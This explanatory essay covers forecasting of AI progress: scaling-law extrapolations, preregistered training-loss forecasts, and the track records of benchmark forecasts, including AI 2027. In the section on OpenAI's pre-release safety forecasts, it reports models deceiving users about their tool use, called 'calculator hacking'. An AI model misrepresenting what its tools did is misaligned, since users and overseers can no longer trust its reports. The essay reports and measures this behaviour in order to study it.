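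The second column is much less reliable than the final score. Nobody retrained GPT-4 leaving out each improvement in turn to measure its effect, and the six estimates add up to 18 because Steinhardt was dividing up a known total. A strict grader could also count the entry on step-by-step reasoning as a miss, because he had mostly been thinking of better prompts, and the gain seems to have come from fine-tuning the model on step-by-step solutions.

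The reasons behind a forecast are easier to check when each has its own probability. Steinhardt did this for some of the sources of improvement he listed for MMLU, the multiple-choice test. He gave a 20% chance that retrieval, in which a model looks up documents as it answers, would contribute. The record-setting GPT-4 result did not use retrieval, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. He also gave a 65% chance that someone would combine a well-balanced large model with extra mathematical text. That forecast can't be scored because OpenAI did not publish enough about GPT-4's training data. Even a sensible reason is a poor one to register if checking it requires information that a company keeps secret.

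The MMLU result fell at Steinhardt's 66th percentile, so both results landed in the middle half of his distributions. This would happen 25% of the time if his distributions were the right width, and 7% of the time if they were half as wide as they should have been. That is mildly encouraging, but he warned that he had made only two forecasts.

### "Similar scaling" as a full forecast

nostalgebraist's expectation of "similar scaling" can now be turned into something that one could score. Suppose that in early 2020 a forecaster had seen the few-shot results of the seven smaller models, up to 13 billion parameters, but not those of GPT-3 itself. Brown and colleagues published the scores for all eight models together, so this is an exercise in hindsight, and nobody made these forecasts at the time.

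The exercise uses one task that had improved steadily, the Winogrande pronoun test, and one that had barely begun to improve, three-digit addition.

| Parameters | Winogrande | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 51.3 | 0.15 |
| 350M | 52.6 | 0.45 |
| 760M | 57.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3B | 59.1 | 0.55 |
| 2.7B | 62.6 | 0.75 |
| 6.7B | 67.4 | 0.90 |
| 13B | 70.0 | 8.40 |

For Winogrande, the best-fitting straight line against the logarithm of model size rises by 9.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and predicts a score of 80.8% at 175 billion. To choose a standard deviation for her forecast, the forecaster can test this method on the data she has. A line through the four smallest models predicts 67.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is 3 points too low. The extrapolation to GPT-3 is slightly longer, and this is only one test, so a standard deviation of 4 points seems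 reasonable.

Addition is much harder to forecast because the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line through all seven scores gives 7.5% for GPT-3, less than the smaller model had already scored. An S-shaped curve through all seven gives 16%, and one through only the last two gives 99.9%. When reasonable methods disagree this much, a forecaster should spread probability over a very wide range of scores.

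Written out, the forecast might look like this:

> GPT-3 will be tested on Winogrande and three-digit addition with 50 examples in the prompt, as the smaller models were. The Winogrande forecast is a normal distribution with a median of 80.8% and a standard deviation of 4 points, because the score has risen steadily at every size. The addition forecast spreads 5% of the probability evenly between 0% and 8.4% and 95% evenly between 8.4% and 100%, because the score has only just begun to rise from near zero. Each forecast will be scored with the CRPS and compared with a baseline forecast of no change from the 13-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

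GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande and 80.4% on addition. The table also includes the harder of ARC's two sets of school science questions, to check whether Winogrande was a lucky choice. The ARC forecast uses the same straight-line method and standard deviation.

| Task | Median forecast | 80% interval | GPT-3's score | CRPS | CRPS of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 80.8 | 75.7 to 85.9 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
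| ARC Challenge | 57.6 | 52.5 to 62.7 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Three-digit addition | 52 | 13 to 90 | 80.4 | 16.5 | 69.7 |

The Winogrande forecast did well, with the result inside the interval and a CRPS about a third of the baseline's. On ARC, the line predicted a score 6 points too high, and the forecast was barely better than predicting no change. Testing the method first on the 13-billion-parameter model would not have given much warning, because predicting its ARC score from the four smallest models gives an error of only 1.5 points. A forecaster who trusted that test might have chosen an even narrower interval.

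The addition forecast is the most open to suspicion, because anyone writing it today knows that the score jumped and will naturally leave room for a jump. A more sceptical forecaster might have spread half the probability evenly below 20% and the other half evenly above it. Her CRPS would have been 31, which is worse than 16.5 but still less than half the baseline's. A forecaster could therefore have beaten the baseline without thinking a jump was likely, as long as she gave one substantial probability.

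A forecaster could have used the results on two-digit addition to make a sharper prediction about three-digit addition. Accuracy on two-digit addition had risen from 8.9% to 55.5% as model size grew fivefold, from 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on three-digit addition was 8.4% at 13 billion, and GPT-3 was 13 times larger. If three-digit addition followed the same path, GPT-3 should score above 55%. The wide forecast gave that only a 46% chance, so a forecaster who believed in the pattern could have raised that probability, registered the reason, and earned a better forecasting score.

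If nostalgebraist had meant by "similar scaling" that each score would continue along a straight line, his forecast would have been about right on Winogrande, somewhat too high on ARC, and 73 points too low on addition. If he had meant an S-shaped curve, his forecast for addition could have been anything from 16% to nearly 100%, depending on which points he fitted the curve to.

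## Forecasts registered before a training run

Anyone who forecasts GPT-3's scores today already knows them, and being careful cannot fully remove that advantage. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the forecaster records the forecast, the data behind it and the scoring rule before seeing the outcome, and stores the record in a way that establishes its date.

The record of a forecast has to include the data, because the forecast depends on which small runs it was fitted to. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about forecasting larger models from smaller ones, lets readers leave out the largest of the small runs and watch the forecasts get worse. If they leave out more, the fit collapses. Someone who chose which small runs to leave out after seeing the large runs could make a method look much better than it is.

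The choice of curve, benchmark and metric gives the forecaster similar freedom. Four plausible curves, five benchmarks and two ways of scoring each benchmark give 40 possible forecasts. If each has a 10% chance of coming close by luck, an average of four will do so, and the forecaster can publish only those. Someone who registers one curve, benchmark and metric in advance has only a 10% chance of coming close by luck.

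Registration doesn't improve the forecast. People can still register all 40 forecasts and later mention only the successes, so readers need to be able to find the others.

### Registries, commits and private notes

| Record | Evidence for the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public registry | An independent organization keeps a dated copy | The author may register several forecasts and mention only one |
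| Commit in a version-control system | A fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files | The author's own computer supplies the date |
| Private note | The author's word | Nobody else can tell whether the author edited it or wrote others |

Version-control software records changes to a set of files, and each saved version is called a commit. Git, the most common such system, labels each commit with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The author can still rewrite the history, including the dates, until someone else has a copy. A commit on a public website is therefore much better evidence of when a forecast was written than one stored only on the author's laptop.

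A private note's author can protect it in a similar way by publishing its hash in advance and the note itself afterwards. This would suit a company that wants to keep a forecast secret during training.

Outsiders also have a better chance of finding failed forecasts when the work around them is public. *Selected Experiment Reports*, from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, links experiments to public discussions, training logs and conclusions, and marks one result as a loose end.

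### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early example. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no results from the run itself. The prediction was very accurate.

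OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended, using only information available before it began. The published graph shows a close match for the third-easiest group. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

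These predictions were far more specific than anything in the dispute over GPT-3. But OpenAI recorded them internally and published them together with the results, on graphs that gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders could not check when the predictions were made, verify the fit, or find out whether OpenAI had made other predictions that failed.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, such as Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did far better.

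### Delphi

Marin publicly made a similar forecast with Delphi, a suite of models it released in May 2026. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one of the small models, explains the design. Marin first wrote a recipe that converts a compute budget into a complete plan for a model, including its size and learning rate (how large an adjustment each training step makes). The recipe helps make the test fair because it leaves the developers less freedom to adjust the large run by hand.

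They then trained small models at several fixed budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, trained on only 7 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1.4-billion-parameter model could have trained on about 35 billion tokens with the same compute. In this kind of design, researchers find the model size that gives the lowest loss at each budget, then extrapolate those losses to larger budgets.

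Marin trained the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 628 billion tokens. The run used 10^23 FLOP, about 333 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The forecast registered before training came within 0.2% of the final loss.

Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small percentage error isn't always impressive. By the formula Gwern used for GPT-3, 333 times the compute lowers the loss by about 24%, and a 0.2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 4% difference in compute. If Delphi's curve is about as steep, Marin's forecast was very good, because the error was less than 1% of the improvement Marin had to predict.

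The choice of scaling law greatly affected the forecast error. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) fitted another standard law, which treats the number of parameters and the amount of text separately, to the 81 small Delphi runs. Its error on the seven larger runs averaged 0.149, more than eight times the 0.0182 average for Marin's own forecasts. Without a registration, readers would not know how many laws Marin had tried before finding one that worked.

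The headline error of 0.2% was probably also a little lucky. For a loss between 2 and 3, that is about 0.004 to 0.006. The other six large runs used only 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP, so their losses should have been easier to forecast. But if Li and Liu measured the same kind of loss as Marin, the errors on those six must have averaged about 0.02.

Li and Liu's preferred method uses TabPFN, a neural network that predicts missing entries in a table from the other rows. Its average error on the seven runs was 0.0093, about half of Marin's, but its error on the largest run was 0.032. Li and Liu made these predictions after the results were available, so Marin's predictions were a harder test.

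### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin uses the same suite to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Below about 10^21 FLOP, the models score close to chance, so Marin makes these forecasts in two steps. It first predicts a measure that improves smoothly with compute. For multiple-choice tests, this is the logarithm of the probability of each option. For tests with written answers, it is bits per byte of text, which falls as the model assigns the text a higher probability. Marin then converts this measure into a score using a sigmoid. It fits the sigmoid to models from outside the suite, because its own small models score too low to show the curve's shape.

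The 0.2% figure applies only to the loss, which is the only forecast Marin describes as preregistered. The benchmark forecasts are likely to be much less accurate. Suppose a score rises from 25% to 75% as the bits per byte fall from 0.60 to 0.55. In the middle of that range, an error of 0.01 in the first step (less than 2%) changes the predicted score by about 11 points. The second step also assumes that a Delphi model scores as well as an outside model that assigns similar probabilities.

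Van Adrichem and colleagues also had trouble with the steep part of the sigmoid in their two-stage forecasts of Delphi's GSM8K score. A developer can therefore predict the loss almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a benchmark score.

### Does beating a forecast confirm the law?

Marin registered another forecast before training a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Marin's had 129 billion parameters but used 16 billion for each token, and its compute budget was again 10^23 FLOP. The Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang (2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, and the finished model had a lower loss.

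A loss below 2.252 would meet a target, but as a test of the scaling law it would still be a prediction error, and the size of the error matters. A loss of 2.250 would mean the law was almost exactly right. A loss of 2.10 would delight the developers but mean the law was badly wrong, since by the GPT-3 formula, lowering the loss from 2.252 to 2.10 would normally take more than four times the compute.

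The model beat the forecast, but that alone is weak evidence for the law and could even count slightly against it. If the law is unbiased, the result has about a 50% chance of falling below the forecast. If a team deliberately registered a cautious figure, that chance might be 90%, so beating the forecast favours deliberate caution over an unbiased law by 1.8 to one. Nothing suggests that Marin did this, but people who want good news at the end of a run have a reason to register a pessimistic number. Registering a range, such as 2.23 to 2.27, would remove much of the temptation because a result below 2.23 would also count as a miss.

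A loss below 2.252 counts against the view that improvements from scale would run out before 10^23 FLOP, since someone who held that view should have expected a noticeably higher loss. It doesn't establish that scale alone produced the improvement, because the developers may also have made the training method work better at large scale than it did in the small runs.

### A forecast frozen during a run

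Marin's Hero Run was larger still, training a model with 535 billion parameters that used 23 billion at a time. Li and Liu recorded a forecast at 10:38 UTC on August 25, 2026, when the run was 3.84% complete and the next measurement of the loss was about five hours away. They gave TabPFN data from four smaller runs and the first five measurements from the Hero Run, and used it to predict the loss at later points in training, with a 90% interval for each.

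Fourteen more measurements had arrived by September 24. The forecast's average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's official scaling law, which Li and Liu had archived at the same time. But the official law used only the four smaller runs, while TabPFN also used measurements from the start of the Hero Run. Without those measurements, TabPFN's error rose to 0.0788, higher than the law's, so its advantage came from the early data. Li and Liu acknowledge this and say they did not test whether the smaller runs improved the forecast any further.

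All 14 measurements fell inside the 90% intervals. Even if they were independent, correct 90% intervals would capture all 14 about 23% of the time, and successive losses in one run are far from independent. Li and Liu's interval for the final loss was also wide, running from 1.850 to 2.455 around a forecast of 2.031. The last measurement they scored, with 85% of training remaining, was 2.2525. That was already inside the interval for the final loss, so the interval would have held even if the loss had not improved any further.

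The forecast for the end of the run was never tested, because the run was marked as crashed in the public log on September 24, soon after that last measurement at 14.61%. If Li and Liu had forecast only the final loss, they would have had nothing to score. Registering forecasts for several points along the curve takes little extra effort and guards against this.

Their record is weaker than a registry entry. They use "pre-registration" to mean a version-controlled timestamp, and they planned to release the timestamped protocol once a journal or conference accepted the paper. They also settled the scoring rules only after the first two of the 14 measurements had arrived. Those two results probably didn't reveal much about which rule would give the forecast a better score, but settling the rules earlier would have avoided the risk.

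### Language models as forecasters

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast training runs, including whether a run is about to fail. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with the run's settings, a description and some of its code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. The table compares the best language model with the best method that only fits a curve to the numbers. The skill scores use a forecast that repeats the last measurement as their baseline.

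| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, loss | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Language models predicted ordinary loss curves only slightly better than a curve fitter that knew nothing about the experiment. A forecaster who registers a loss curve prediction should therefore include a curve fitter as a baseline. The language models had a larger advantage in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and the curves are much noisier.

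None of the methods could reliably warn of a failure. When a failing run had only 2% of its budget left before the failure, the best language models ranked it above a healthy run as the likelier to fail about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of failures. (A simple threshold caught more, but it read the same quantity that the researchers had used to label many of the failures.)

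Seeing similar runs improved the forecasts most. Adding three related runs to the prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%, whereas letting models work as agents with a programming environment cost 2 to 5 times as much and usually helped little or not at all. The models could also use a description of a change before it affected the curve. In some of the small runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, they froze part of the network after the observed 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

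Zhao and colleagues fixed the main test sets and recorded their hashes before evaluating any model, which kept them from dropping inconvenient runs afterward. But the runs were already finished and public, so the language models could have been trained on some of them. On 129 runs that appeared later, Sol and Opus still had a skill of 0.74, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of their success on loss curves.

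### A registration that changed twice

Researchers at OpenAI registered forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after its release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted problems in 20 categories, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use, and used the resulting rates as their forecasts.

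On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, researchers registered three predictions with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The first was that their simulation would estimate the model's rates of misbehaviour more accurately than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The second was that the simulation would also beat estimates based on "challenging prompts", which had caused earlier models to misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

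After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They kept the same categories, measurement period, scoring rule and statistical tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. Then they discovered two mistakes in the baselines. One was in the challenging-prompts estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was that they had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

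The table gives the p-value for each comparison at each stage. This is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation had no real advantage over the baseline. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
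| Revised after release, before inspection | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after inspection | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that the team registered before release support neither claim. The revised forecasts strongly support the claim about challenging prompts, and the corrected ones barely support it. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions and say readers should not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. Both corrections made their own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of choosing a convenient answer.

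The April registration is still weaker evidence than the March one, which was made before any outcomes existed. By April 20, the model had been in use for weeks and OpenAI had the conversations. Outsiders have to trust that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes or learned enough about the model's behaviour to influence the revision.

The paper also emphasizes the categories in which the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 8 of these 11 categories, and in 11 of all 20. None of the registered hypotheses was specifically about large changes, although developers have good reason to care about them, and one can identify these categories only after seeing the outcomes. Selecting them also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it removes most of the cases in which a forecast of no change would do well.

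The prediction about new kinds of misbehaviour held, assuming the team's audit would have noticed anything that occurred at least ten times in its sample of about 700,000 replies. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

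Revising a method is less of a problem if each version is tested on new data. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that makes routine decisions for a customer-service agent. Vatsa and Eiers rebuilt it twice to fix problems exposed by the previous test, but each time they froze the new version and drew a new set of test tasks. They say they recorded every test publicly before seeing any result. OpenAI could have done something similar by scoring the April forecasts on conversations from May.

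### Registering the small decisions

A single registration at the start of a project can't cover every choice that comes up later. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) introduces a neural network layer that learns to carry out algorithms on much larger inputs than those it trained on. Mohsenvand registered forecasts many times during the project, including before comparing the layer with weaker versions of itself and before a test in which saved models helped choose new training examples.

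Some of the registrations fix details that a researcher could otherwise choose after seeing the scores, such as which checkpoint to report. While one version was learning depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, its score fell to 73% at one checkpoint, but all three training runs later reached 100%. Mohsenvand had registered the last checkpoint as the one to report. It scored 100%, but if training had ended during a dip, Mohsenvand would have had to report the lower score.

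Mohsenvand did not follow every plan exactly. The network reported for quickselect, an algorithm that finds, say, the tenth-smallest number in a list, used a different training setting from the registered one. The paper gives both settings. It also marks which choices in its main benchmark comparison were made after the results.

The same openness helps readers judge two results on CLUTRR, a set of stories that test whether a model can work out how people are related. The layer got every longer story right when it received the relationships as a diagram, but Mohsenvand had already scored four earlier designs on the same test stories. It scored 64.6% when it worked from the text with the help of a language model. For that version, Mohsenvand made every choice using separate stories and looked at the test stories once, so the lower score is the better guide to how the method would do on new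 stories.

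## How benchmark forecasts have turned out

Marin and OpenAI forecast the results of their own training runs, so they knew the size of the models and the data they would be trained on. Most public forecasts are about the best score any developer will report by a certain date, so the forecaster also has to guess what companies will build. People have made such forecasts, with numbers and deadlines, since 2021. The early ones were mostly too low. Of those for 2025, some were too high and some too low, but the errors were usually smaller.

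### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2022 and 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from forecasters on the Hypermind platform. They gave probability distributions for the best score at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score was then about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022, but the score reached 50.3%. They also underestimated the MMLU score. Both results were far out in the right tails of their distributions, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

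Judging from casual conversation, Steinhardt thought that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. He registered his own forecasts for 2023, and after the results came in at 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, he ranked the forecasters. The Metaculus crowd came first, with Steinhardt just behind. Next came the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, followed by that contest's superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects. Hypermind's forecasters came last.

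Hypermind ranked low because of its MMLU forecast. In July 2022, its median for June 2023 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt objected at the time that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than his but still contained the result. One of them later suggested that the website partly caused the errors. This person recalled that in the first year it limited how wide a distribution could be, which would explain some of the apparent overconfidence, and that it displayed the current record, which may have kept uninformed guesses low.

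The ranking depends on only two results, neither of which the tournament's participants had forecast. Their forecasts were for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared the 2024 distributions with newer forecasts on Metaculus. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both chances would have been 5% if those percentiles had been right. The comparison was a sensible stopgap, but it measured agreement with Metaculus more than accuracy.

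Steinhardt had previously thought that AI experts were worse forecasters than generalists. He suggested two reasons for the reversal. Experts who register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and they may also think harder when they have to write down a number than in casual conversation.

### Experts and superforecasters in the tournament

In the tournament, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test made up of questions about long texts.

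| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the true ratio may be little higher than for a single question.

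Some of the difference came from how closely forecasters followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached that summer. Many had apparently not heard of Minerva's result or had no time to revise their forecasts.

The experts may also have been optimistic about their own subjects. Climate technology experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting faster progress than the superforecasters made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two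 groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This suggests that forecasters need a good reason to depart from a trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or quantities that move slowly, so the results don't imply that predicting no change works for benchmarks, and it would have failed badly on MATH.

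The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people's accuracy on these questions correlated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results did little to help decide whose warnings or reassurances about the more distant future to believe.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 attracted 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organizers. In the table, the starting scores include those for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Revenue is the December figure multiplied by twelve, and the last column covers only respondents who also gave an 80% interval.

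| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 | Share of 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

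The respondents' median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percent were off by 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30.

Their 80% intervals were also well calibrated, containing the result 81% of the time when averaged over the five benchmarks. But only about two in five respondents gave a valid interval, and they were probably the more careful ones.

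The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, the set of cybersecurity problems. Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes from the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Some had relied on how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend in the scores. Others thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks, but the companies did publish them.

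The respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that the new reasoning models were especially suited to programming, or that companies would work hard to raise this score. Others expected the score to rise quickly from 72% toward its ceiling, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly correct and found it slightly puzzling that the score hadn't come closer to 90%. It thought the shortfall might be due to chance.

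The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the result partly because opposite errors offset each other. The median was about 30% below the eventual result before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters first failed to foresee a jump and then expected too much from it. Also, OpenAI measured the starting score of 24%, while Epoch AI measured the final score of 40.7%. Epoch AI's own best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

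The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The starting value was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. The correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct total gives only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure explains some of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth.

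Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, had the same pattern of errors. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She points out that the usual complaint is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

The survey also tests short against long timelines better than a bet between two people can. Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better, and those who expected this later averaged 0.059. The gap is small given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and one at least as large would often occur by chance (p = 0.39).

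Respondents with short timelines tended to predict higher scores, but the survey could not show whether models that master the benchmarks are close to replacing workers.

### Three forecasts for one benchmark

At least two other prominent forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best AI agents would reach 87% by the beginning of 2026. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025.

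According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The record was 80.9% by the end of the year, so all three forecasts were too high. The forecast in *AI 2027* was still unmet half a year after its target date.

The errors in these three forecasts are hardly independent, because the forecasters were all looking at the same recent progress and the same remaining distance to 100%. All three forecasts may also have been affected by the faulty tests that OpenAI later found, which may have held scores down and which none of the forecasters could have known about.

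How badly *AI 2027* missed also depends on the starting score. The project started from 72%, so it predicted a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5, about a fifth of that. But the 72% was o3's best of five attempts. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the record at the time of publication at about 64%. From that score, the predicted gain was 21 points and the actual gain was 10.5, or half.

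### How fast reality was moving compared with *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's other numerical predictions in the same way, by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means reality was on schedule. Averaging the predictions within each category, and then averaging the categories, gave an overall pace between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

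The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average by category because it was less interested in computing power than in what AI could do with it. This is reasonable, and the project chose the less flattering figure, but the choice considerably changes when the takeoff would happen. In the scenario, the takeoff runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about December 2027 to July 2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028. It would have been better to fix the weights when the scenario came out.

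The scenario's business predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for the leading company. The project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One exception was its prediction that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, because the project now thought the lead was at most 2 months. A reader complained that the project hadn't said which company was leading, and that it had given itself credit for predicting that developers would update models "frequently" without defining the word.

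One strange result concerned time horizons. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

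The best 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. But the project had drawn that trajectory incorrectly in the graph it published with the scenario, and the horizon had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

Readers had been testing the scenario against a published curve that turned out to be wrong. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year, almost ten times as long, and called this strong evidence against the forecasting model behind it. That was a fair conclusion from the published graph.

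Graders should use the published curve, because it was the only one readers could check. The corrected curve is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model, but readers should still treat it with some caution, because people look harder for mistakes in forecasts that seem to have failed.

### Later assessments of *AI 2027*

Assessments from late 2026 are less systematic and disagree. In the scenario, AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. At the start of the year, the AI Futures Project judged progress towards this to be behind schedule. But in November, METR reported on several weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

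The blogger Zvi concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. But the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. METR measured how fast the models improved, whatever the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That leaves a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

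Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has changed his forecast twice. By early 2026, his median for full automation of coding had moved to 2029. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be* (2026) quoted him as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

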